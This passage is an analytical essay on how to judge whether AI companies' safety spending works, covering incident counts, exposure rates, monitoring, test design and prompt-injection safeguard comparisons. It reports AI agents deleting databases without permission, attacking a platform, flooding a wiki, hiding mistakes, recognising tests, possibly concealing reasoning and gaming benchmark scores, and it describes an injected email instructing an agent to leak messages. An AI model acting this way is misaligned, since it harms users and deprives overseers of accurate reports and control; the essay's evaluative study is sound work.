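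Meta credited better detection and changes to how it ranks posts. Showing people fewer borderline posts may cost very little, so we can't tell from even a real fall in prevalence what the $5 billion achieved. An average can also hide a concentrated problem. If hate speech made up 3 percent of views in a language that accounted for 1 percent of Facebook's traffic, and there were none elsewhere, the overall figure would be only 3 in 10,000.

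In 2022 the accounting firm EY, which Meta had hired, concluded that Meta had calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 fairly, according to Meta's own criteria. That rules out simple errors and invented numbers, but it doesn't show whether the criteria cover what hurts people. Meta loosened its rules on hateful content in January 2025, and posts that the rules now allow no longer count towards prevalence, even if people see them just as often.

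### Why AI is harder to measure

Harm fell with some kinds of spending. PG&E's fast-trip settings interrupted the process by which a branch starts a fire, and the company extended them to all its high-risk lines the year after a pilot on about half of them. Tree clearing cost far more but worked less well. The measures that showed this difference counted harmful events relative to exposure, such as accidents per departure or fires on days of similar risk. BP's injury rate also measured an outcome, but for a different danger. The miles of line PG&E cleared were only an output, and the share of compute an AI company spends on safety is even further removed from harm.

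AI companies have far fewer comparable events to count. Rose's data contain about 980 accidents over 726 airline-years, and her main estimate still fell just short of statistical significance. If five AI companies had serious accidents as often as her airlines did, a ten-year study of them would include about 67. The uncertainty would be nearly four times as large, so the effect would have to be about four times the one Rose found before it could be distinguished from chance. Such a study would have no data on catastrophes that have never happened.

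AI products also change too quickly for a simple comparison over time. Power lines changed little between 2018 and 2022, so Warner and colleagues could compare them across those years. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and people then use the new one for tasks they would not have given the old one. If accidents rise, the safeguards may have become worse, or people may be using the model for more dangerous work.

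AI companies also lack common reporting standards. They have no shared definition of an incident and no agreed measure of use for calculating incident rates. American airlines use an official definition of an accident, and California's electricity companies report fires to a regulator. Until AI companies have common standards, one that looks hard for problems could easily seem more dangerous than one that doesn't, as may have happened with Rose's large airlines.

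Unlike airlines and refineries, AI developers can run the same model on the same tasks thousands of times, with a safeguard on and then off, without waiting years for accidents. Warner and colleagues had no such test of the fast-trip settings, so they had to compare different years.

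## Which results would count as a safety outcome?

A company learns from switching a safeguard on and off only if it measures the right thing. The most direct measure of safety is harm itself, such as a stolen password or a deleted database. The other measures, ordered from closest to harm to furthest, are incidents and near misses, failures in everyday use, failures in tests, and the safeguards a company has in place. Measures further from harm are less informative about safety, but they are usually easier to collect.

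The rate of serious failures in everyday use is probably the best single measure for judging a spending pledge, because serious harms are rare and a model can do well in tests that miss the real danger. But failure rates, harm counts and test scores can each improve while people become less safe.

### Harm in the world

A harm is a loss that somebody actually suffers. For example, in July 2026 the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents added an entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), on reports from multiple developers that the model had deleted important files and databases without permission. Safety spending should prevent such losses, so a fall in their number would be good evidence that the spending works.

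The monitor can't provide that number. It relies on press reports, so the number of entries depends partly on what journalists find interesting, and an AI system wrote the summary of this case. One entry could cover three lost folders or three hundred lost databases. A better measure would add up what customers lost, in money or in hours of recovery work. Someone would also have to decide how much of each loss to attribute to the model, since a developer may have given it far more access than the task required. Even a good count would miss the worst harms, which, like explosions at BP's refineries, are too rare to track this way.

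### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system does something seriously unauthorised, whether or not anyone suffers a loss. In a near miss, luck or a late intervention prevents the loss. Incidents and near misses are more common than catastrophes and often have similar causes, so they can give an earlier warning.

The best-known incident of 2026 is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack independently with Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A company could count this as one incident or as 700, and the choice would greatly change its yearly total.

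The definition of an incident can matter even more. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI knew about the posts but had not disclosed them. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI later said the posts didn't amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under OpenAI's definition, the episode would add nothing to a count of security incidents, though it would add about 17,000 to a count of unauthorised posts.

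OpenAI has since started to publish regular reports. It released the first six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026. According to CNA, these include cases of models hiding mistakes from users, writing instructions for later versions of themselves, and uploading files to the internet so that they could cite them. OpenAI warned that the six were not a complete account and should not be taken as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. A fall in the number of reports would therefore not show that its models had become safer.

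The publication schedule could also distort a trend, even when there is good reason to investigate complex cases for longer. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no fixed timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. If a company had two serious incidents every quarter and published them six months late, its public record at the end of the year would show two in each of the first two quarters and none since. This would look like an improvement even though the rate of serious incidents hadn't changed. The company could prevent this by dating each incident to when it occurred and stating how many cases are still under investigation.

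According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. Google is not on the newspaper's list. Its agents may cause fewer incidents, or it may find fewer of them or report them differently, so the list can't be used to rank the companies.

### Why a better company can look worse

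A company that monitors its models more closely finds more incidents. For example, a company's agents might cause 100 incidents in a year, of which its staff detect 20. If the company then spends heavily on safety, better training might cut the total to 60, while better monitoring lets staff detect 48. Reported incidents would more than double, although actual incidents fell by 40 percent. A rival that still had 100 incidents and detected 20 would report fewer and look much safer.

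After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more compute into monitoring its models' written reasoning, so that it could intervene sooner when they misbehave. If the monitoring works, OpenAI should find incidents it would previously have missed, so a rise in its reported incidents over the next year would be weak evidence that its models had become worse.

To correct for better detection, a company can keep the old monitoring system running alongside the new one for a while and compare years using only what the old system finds. It can also plant violations, such as an agent that staff have instructed to copy a forbidden file, and measure what share the monitors catch. If they catch 80 percent of the planted violations and find 48 real ones, the true number is about 48 ÷ 0.8, or 60. This estimate is reliable only if the planted violations are about as hard to spot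 as the real ones, and they may well be easier, because staff can only plant what they have thought of.

Another method uses two separate searches of the same records. Say the company's staff find 40 incidents and outside researchers find 30, with 20 on both lists. The outsiders found half of the incidents that the staff knew about, so their 30 are probably about half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

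Ten of those 60 would be incidents that neither group found. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The calculation tends to give too low a number when some incidents are hard for everyone to find, because those are missing from both lists.

Companies might still prefer not to look if they expect critics to punish them for what they find. But disclosure can improve a company's reputation. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed some alarming things it didn't have to disclose. His opinion of the company improved moderately overall, provided that it had not left out the worst.

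### Dividing by use

Incident counts also depend on exposure, or how much a company's systems are used. In the table below, which uses invented companies, company A has more incidents than company B but also five times as many agent sessions.

| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents in a year | 30 | 12 |
| Agent sessions | 10 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million sessions | 3 | 6 |
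| Actions per session | 20 | 100 |
| Total actions | 200 million | 200 million |
| Incidents per 100 million actions | 15 | 6 |

Company A looks worse than Company B on the raw count but better per session. B's agents take five times as many actions in each session, though, so B looks safer per action. Both rates are correct. Someone deciding whether to start a session would want the rate per session, while an engineer comparing how reliably the two agents behave would want the rate per action.

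The choice of unit also affects comparisons over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, was working on its own for longer. When sessions grow longer, incidents per session can rise even though each action is as safe as before. Measuring incidents per action has a different problem, because reading a file and deleting a database each count as one action. A company should therefore report risky actions separately, or its incident rate will fall whenever its agents do more harmless work.

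Incidents during training and internal testing also need a measure of exposure other than customer use, perhaps the number of actions that agents take with internet access. The Hugging Face attack, for example, didn't come from a customer's session, so it would make no sense to count such attacks per ChatGPT user.

Exposure can also fall suddenly. Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, after Claude took unauthorised actions. Most of it had resumed by 1 September, but some high-risk training environments were still on hold until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring tools, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such a pause protects people while it lasts. It would also reduce the number of training incidents even if safeguards stayed the same,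 and the number could rise again when training restarts.

Studies should still report totals alongside rates. The rate is the better measure of whether the company's safeguards have improved, but the danger to everyone else depends more on the total, which can rise even as the rate falls if use grows enough.

### Failures in everyday use

A failure in deployed use occurs when a released model breaks a stated rule, even if the consequences are minor and nobody complains. The model might invent a source, hide an error or change a file it was told to leave alone. Such failures are much more common than serious incidents, so a company can detect a change in their rate sooner.

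Finding cases where a chatbot behaved badly means examining real conversations. OpenAI has described using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, and then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of its rules for model behaviour.

Searching only the conversations in which the user's mood worsens is a good way to discover new kinds of failure, but it can't measure how common they are. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations. If 2 percent of those contain a failure, and 1 percent of the rest do, there are 200 failures in the first group and 900 in the second. A company that searched only the first group would find 18 percent of the failures and estimate the failure rate at 2 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

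The search would also miss failures that please users. A model that flatters a user into a bad decision may leave the user happier. If a company trained its model to keep users cheerful, this signal would weaken while the failures continued. OpenAI says it does not use sentiment as a training target, which avoids the most direct version of this problem.

To estimate a rate, a company needs to check randomly chosen conversations, much as Meta does for its prevalence figures. To compare two periods, it should also use the same judges for both, because a new AI judge may be stricter than the old one. Even then, the sample can leave people out. OpenAI searches only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and people who refuse may use ChatGPT for more sensitive work.

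The seriousness of failures matters more for this measure than for any other in the ranking. A model that invents half as many book titles as its predecessor but deletes twice as many databases can have a much lower overall failure rate and still be more dangerous. A company should decide in advance which failures are serious and report them separately. The most serious failures tend to be rare, so the company would have to check many more conversations to measure how often they happen.

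### Failures in tests

Most published safety results come from tests, in which researchers give a model prepared tasks and count how often it misbehaves. Tests are quick and repeatable, and they can cover dangers too serious to wait for in real use. They also provide the only direct evidence a company can have before releasing a model.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a recent example. Its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, gives it a score of 2.3 out of 10 for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. According to MINT Research's summary, the score comes from about 3,200 sessions based on some 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios. One AI model investigated how Opus 5 behaved, sometimes acting as a user, and another judged the results.

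Anthropic cautions in the card that the scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are mainly useful for comparing models. Opus 5's score does not mean that the model misbehaves 23 percent of the time. A fall from 2.3 to 1.8 on the same scenarios with the same judge would be encouraging, but it couldn't be converted into a number of incidents prevented.

Short tests can also miss behaviour that develops slowly. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that some problems appear only over long tasks or repeated conversations. In 2026, for example, OpenAI took an internal model offline after serious problems. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company as saying its existing tests had not captured the behaviour it saw in real use.

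OpenAI responded by building new tests from the failures it had observed. It reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. Tests of this kind are probably the most useful for judging safety spending, because someone has checked the link between the score and real behaviour, even if it was the developer. However, they cover only failures that have already happened. If engineers train a model until it passes them, the company also needs new tests, because the old ones will then measure only how well the model has learned to avoid known failures.

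### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better in the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, checked whether Opus 5 could tell the difference before the model was released. According to MINT Research, the model raised the possibility, unprompted, that it was being tested in 9.8 percent of cases, and it could reliably tell tests from real use when asked to.

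Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. To see how much it could matter, imagine a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but only 1 percent of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10 percent of them, the test result is

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 5 = 4.6 percent

which is close to the truth. If a later version recognises 90 percent of the tests, the result falls to 1.4 percent. The company could report that it had cut misbehaviour by more than two thirds, although in real use nothing had changed.

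Opus 5's 9.8 percent includes only the cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test, so it is less reassuring than this calculation makes it look. The model could reliably tell tests from real use when asked, so it may have recognised many more tests without saying so. A lower figure in later models wouldn't prove that they recognise fewer tests, because CSIS points to recent work suggesting that future models may learn to omit or hide parts of their written reasoning. However, a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise.

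A more direct check is to compare test results with a random sample of real use. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of tests but 5 percent of similar real tasks, the tests are misleading, whatever the reason. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern about research done by AI systems. Safety research may be harder to automate than capability research because safety is harder to measure, and models that hide misbehaviour would make it even harder to tell whether safety is improving.

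### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety test scores can also improve because models become more capable. A stronger model may answer more questions truthfully because it knows more, even if its developer did no safety research.

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examines how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. Ren and colleagues gave dozens of chat models a range of general ability tests and combined the results into one capability score for each model. They then calculated how strongly the models' scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that capability score and with the compute used in training. Many of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability, meaning that more capable models tended to get better safety scores. A company could therefore present ordinary progress on such a benchmark as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls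 safetywashing.

Their approach suggests a simple correction. Suppose that, across many existing models, a benchmark follows this line:

expected safety score = 30 + 0.6 × capability score

A company's old model has a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 60, exactly as the line predicts. Its new model has a capability score of 75 and a safety score of 77. The line predicts a safety score of 75 for the new model, so we would expect 15 of the 17 points gained from greater capability alone, and only the other 2 might reflect something more.

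That correction can subtract too much. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, in which case the line already includes the results of past safety spending, and subtracting everything that rises with capability would remove some real achievements. Ren and colleagues also note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a meaningless test could be unrelated to capability too. A high correlation is a reason to doubt that safety spending caused an improvement, but not a reason to doubt the improvement itself. Users benefit from a more truthful model whatever made it truthful.

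Ren and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, so their results for particular benchmarks may not apply to today's models. But the problem has probably become more pressing. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a safety score rises steadily with capability, it would now rise about twice as fast even if safety research stayed the same.

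### Safeguards, and what a block means

The measure furthest from harm is whether a company has safeguards and is running them. This is an output rather than an outcome, but it is worth recording because a filter can't protect anyone on a platform where it is switched off, as Anthropic found with its contractors' conversations.

Companies also report how often their safeguards intervene. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action its research agents take on its main internal platform before the action is carried out. Of more than a billion screening decisions in August 2026, about one in 47,000 was a block, which comes to at least 21,000 blocks that month.

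It is tempting to read this as 21,000 accidents prevented, or as proof that agents behave well 99.998 percent of the time. It is neither, because the number of blocks depends on three things at once:

blocks = harmful actions × share caught + harmless actions × false-alarm rate

The table shows three invented situations, each with a billion decisions and about 21,300 blocks.

| Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
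| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22,000 | 20,900 | 400 | 1,100 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,300 | 180,000 |
| 100 | 90 | 21,210 | 10 |

In the first case, the safeguard works well. In the second, it misses nine out of ten harmful actions. In the third, the agents hardly ever misbehave, and nearly all the blocks interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's figure of one in 47,000 is consistent with all three cases. The last column is the one that matters for safety, and a block count gives no information about it.

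A change in the count is just as uncertain. Fewer blocks could mean that the agents behave better, that they have found ways round the screening or that the company has relaxed its rules. MINT Research reports that Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene in customers' work 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5, another of its models, under a policy that permits some security work and restricts more dangerous kinds. MINT Research points out that this figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifiers miss or how many harmless ones they stop. Fewer interventions may help legitimate programmers, but they don't show whether the model is more or less safe.

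OpenAI similarly cautions in *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for developers, that a flag from its monitoring of customers' agents means only that someone should review what the agent did. The monitoring can flag legitimate activity and can miss real problems.

Block counts are still useful. A sudden jump from one in 47,000 to one in 5,000 would be a good reason to investigate, and engineers need to know how often blocks interrupt useful work. To show protection, though, Anthropic would have to estimate how many harmful actions got through, by planting known violations or carefully checking a random sample of the actions it allowed. That is harder than counting blocks. Chan and colleagues think that recording incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight takes somewhat more effort than the simplest measures, and that reviewing how well past oversight worked takes the most.

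### Measures that should move together

Five measures, used together as Chan and colleagues recommend, would probably be enough to judge a safety spending pledge. The table gives invented results for a company before and after it increased its spending. For each measure, it also gives the most likely innocent or misleading explanation if only that measure had improved.

| Measure | Before | After | If only this improved |
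| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents found per 100 million risky agent actions | 9 | 6 | Staff may be missing more incidents |
| Share of planted violations that monitoring catches | 60 percent | 80 percent | Agents may behave as badly as before |
| Serious failures per 100,000 randomly chosen conversations | 40 | 25 | People may be giving the model easier tasks |
| Score on new safety tests, compared with equally capable models | Average | 6 points above average | The model may recognise the tests |
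| Losses that customers report, per million users | $40,000 | $25,000 | The company may have had a lucky year |

Together, these results would be good evidence that the company's systems had become safer. The reported incident rate fell by a third even though the company was catching a larger share of incidents. Dividing each reported rate by the share of planted violations caught gives an estimate of 15 real incidents before and 7.5 after, so the true rate may have halved. The sample of conversations and the customers' losses come from different records, so a single mistake is less likely to explain all the results.

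The measures won't always agree, and a rise in reported incidents doesn't necessarily mean failure. If the company had found 10 incidents per 100 million risky actions instead of 6, with the same improvement in monitoring, the estimated true rate would still have fallen from 15 to 12.5. But if serious failures in everyday conversations had risen at the same time, better test scores should not outweigh those failures. The company would need to find out whether people were using the model for more dangerous work or the model's safeguards had stopped working outside the laboratory.

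## How could anyone show that the spending caused the improvement?

If all five measures improved after a company raised its safety budget, its systems would very probably be safer, but the budget might not be the reason. The new model might make fewer mistakes of every kind, or the riskiest customers might have left. To credit the spending, someone has to compare two levels of risk, for equally capable models doing the same work:

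effect of the spending = risk without it − risk with it

Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the spending, so they have to find a stand-in for it. They also have to show that the money produced a safeguard that would not otherwise have existed, and that the safeguard reduces risk. Most of the evidence on AI is about whether safeguards reduce risk.

### Switching a safeguard off

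The cleanest comparison is to run one model on the same tasks with and without a safeguard. The model's capability and use are identical in both runs, so only the safeguard or chance can explain a difference. Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reports several such comparisons for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, an email that the agent has to summarise might contain hidden text telling it to send out confidential messages.

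The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The coding safeguard checks incoming material for planted instructions. The browsing safeguard also blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Model | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03 | 2.09 |
| Coding, 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each | Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
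| Web browsing, 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 0.08 |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios with 10 attempts each | Opus 5 | 3.70 | 0 |

The coding safeguard stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against either model, and the browsing safeguard stopped more than 99 percent. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against these attacks, but weaker evidence about real attackers, who rarely know the exact system they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. On the other hand, the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so it may have been poorly suited to Opus 5.

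How much a safeguard helps depends heavily on how many times an attacker tries. If a safeguard cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 1 percent to 0.3 percent, an attacker who tries 200 times still has a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once, down from 87 percent. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the older Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers had broken through 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

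Researchers can use the same method to check the tests. According to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse. The ordinary test results therefore made the model look slightly safer than it was.

An on-off comparison can still mislead if it uses the wrong measure. Anthropic passes some flagged requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8. With this fallback on, the system scored slightly worse on some aspects of alignment, because Opus 4.8 is less well aligned. But Anthropic believes the combination is safer than Opus 5 alone, because the older model is less capable of causing damage. An evaluator who looked only at the alignment scores would conclude that the fallback should be switched off.

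The method also doesn't work for safety training, because engineers can't remove it from a finished model the way they switch off a filter. They would have to train a second copy without it, which is expensive for a large model.

### Introducing it one product at a time

Laboratory comparisons leave out real users. A company can test a safeguard with real users by introducing it in one product before another. Suppose its coding agent gets the safeguard in March and its browsing agent in June. Between February and April, serious failures fall from 40 to 22 per 100,000 sessions in the coding agent and from 30 to 27 in the browsing agent.

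The browsing agent improved by a tenth without the safeguard, perhaps because both products received a better model. If the coding agent would also have improved by a tenth, its rate would have fallen to 36 anyway. The safeguard's estimated effect is then the fall from 36 to 22, a reduction of 39 percent. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the reduction at 45 percent.

This calculation depends on the two products following the same trend without the safeguard. If attackers blocked in the coding agent moved to the browsing agent, they would raise the browsing agent's failure rate and make the safeguard look better than it was. Managers might also choose the coding agent because it had just had an unusually bad month, in which case it would probably have improved anyway. A company with many products can reduce the second problem by choosing at random which products get the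 safeguard first.

Accidental gaps in coverage are less useful. When Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, the company had both filtered and unfiltered traffic. But the contractors mostly had short conversations as part of their job, so any difference between their conversations and customers' could have had many causes.

Deliberately leaving some users without protection is hard to justify if a safeguard is ready and clearly works. It is easier to justify when engineers can't install the safeguard everywhere at once, or when the safeguard might do more harm than good by blocking legitimate work.

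### Comparing one model with the next

Companies most often compare a new model with its predecessor. Without any safeguards, the success rate of coding attacks was 92 percent lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8, a larger reduction than the coding safeguard produced in either model.

Greater capability, the obvious rival explanation, doesn't explain all the results. Without safeguards, 29.7 percent of the browsing attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 3.70 percent against Opus 5, although Anthropic considers the two models on a par at AI research. Something other than general ability must therefore matter, most likely differences in training. The system card doesn't include the cost of that training, so the comparison can't connect the improvement to a budget.

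Comparisons between reports are worse because the tests change. In February, VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. In July, Anthropic reported a 7 percent success rate for coding attacks on Opus 4.8, a later model. Harder attacks are a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in safety. Anthropic avoided this problem within the July report by testing the old and new models against the same attacks.

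A more basic problem with using an earlier model as the comparison is that capabilities change too. Thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is going up. The post quotes Anthropic's assessment that alignment risk was "very low" but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The safety spending may still have worked, because the right comparison is Opus 4.8 without that spending. That model might have been far more dangerous than either the actual Opus 4.8 or its predecessors.

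### What $18,000 of research bought

None of these comparisons varies the amount of money. To test its effect directly, a funder could give different budgets to similar problems. For example, it could pair 20 safety problems by difficulty and toss a coin to decide which problem in each pair gets $200,000 and which gets $50,000. A year later, independent testers would score the results. The average difference in scores within pairs would show what the extra $150,000 bought, at least for problems where progress is easy to score.

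Neither of two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 assigned budgets at random, but both recorded what the research cost and what it achieved.

The first, published in April, concerned a problem that may arise when AI systems become smarter than the people supervising them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small, weak model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher labelled examples, with many mistakes, and the researchers looked for ways to train the student to do better than its teacher. They measured progress as:

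performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60 and a student trained on correct labels scores 80. A student that scores 64.6 has recovered 23 percent of the gap, and one that scores 79.4 has recovered 97 percent.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a total of 800 hours over five days and recovered 97 percent. The agents cost about $18,000 in compute and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid people in its second experiment, their week would have cost $16,800. Similar sums therefore seem to have produced very different results, although the researchers' estimate excludes their compute, and the agents started with the researchers'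 code.

The 97 percent figure is probably too high. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. On a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the teacher. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

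The best method still worked on new kinds of problems, recovering 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, according to Import AI (2026). A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, within the margin of error. They suspect they used the method badly. On the evidence so far, though, the $18,000 paid for a good solution to a research problem but did not measurably improve a product.

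The $18,000 also leaves out work that people did before the agents started. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that humans chose the problem and created the scoring system. That work may be the expensive part, since Cotton-Barratt (2026) says in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing the measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

### Ten failures at $4 an hour

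The second experiment was closer to the safety work that companies do on their products. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. The misbehaviour included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

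For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better training method. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was:

headroom closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. With two benchmarks, closing 40 percent of the headroom on one and 10 percent on the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 percent. Closing 80 percent on one and nothing on the other gives zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

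For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the agents selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and reduced misbehaviour in simulated conversations for almost every failure. These results make it much less likely that the agents had merely fitted their methods to the test. But the improvements were far from complete. In two later runs on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23 and 29 percent of the possible improvement.

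Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure, plus the cost of the chips for training. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. A researcher who used the full eight hours would have earned $1,200. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

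The contest favoured the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, and luck usually inflates the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods achieved nothing and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the best would typically appear to gain about 8 points. Chen and colleagues accept both objections and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

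In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on a simulated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

The seven-point difference on this one audit may understate the benefit of the full training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, while the full training had to prepare the model for everything customers might do, so it may have prevented many failures that the audit didn't cover.

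The same problem limits the main experiment. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as "only proxies" for misbehaviour in deployment, and they didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. The models were research subjects, so the improvements didn't make any customer safer. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, too late for a half-hour training run and a quick test to detect. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) announced the work under a broader title than the paper now has, and "well-characterized" describes the failures tested more accurately.

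Cheap research could increase risk if people trust it too much. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model because it wrongly believed the model was safe. This is less of a worry in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where the agents had fixed benchmarks to meet, but more of a worry for the problems the experiment left out.

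### How many sessions a test needs

Even a well-designed comparison can fail because serious failures are rare. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Opus 5 ran about 3,200 sessions and did find misbehaviour. Suppose that an audit of the same size found no cases of one serious failure, such as deleting a customer's database. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

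(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 3,200 sessions, p is about 1 in 1,070. At that rate, a company whose customers ran 10 million sessions a month could have about 9,400 such failures a month and still have a 1 in 20 chance that the audit would find none.

Even that limit is too optimistic, because the audit ran about 1,600 scenarios twice each. If the second run always gave the same result as the first, the audit would have only 1,600 independent sessions, and the limit would be about 1 in 530. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the audit. Many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult, so failures might be rarer in ordinary use, but customers will also do things nobody thought to include.

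The perfect browsing result for Opus 5 needs the same caution. Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios than the 1,290 attempts. With no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. The evidence that the safeguard helped is much stronger, because attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios without it and in none with it. If the safeguard made no difference, the chance that all 11 successes would occur without it is about 1 in 2,000.

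To detect a change in a rare failure, a study needs many more sessions:

sessions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent in a two-sided test, which can detect a rise or a fall. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂ (its statistical power). To detect a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the study needs about 470,000 sessions in each group.

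| Fall in the failure rate | Sessions needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million | 47 million |

In every row, the expected number of failures across both groups is about 70. The study has to run enough sessions to observe roughly that many, so rarer failures require more sessions. Two audits of 3,200 sessions each could reliably detect a halving only if the original failure rate was at least about 1 in 70.

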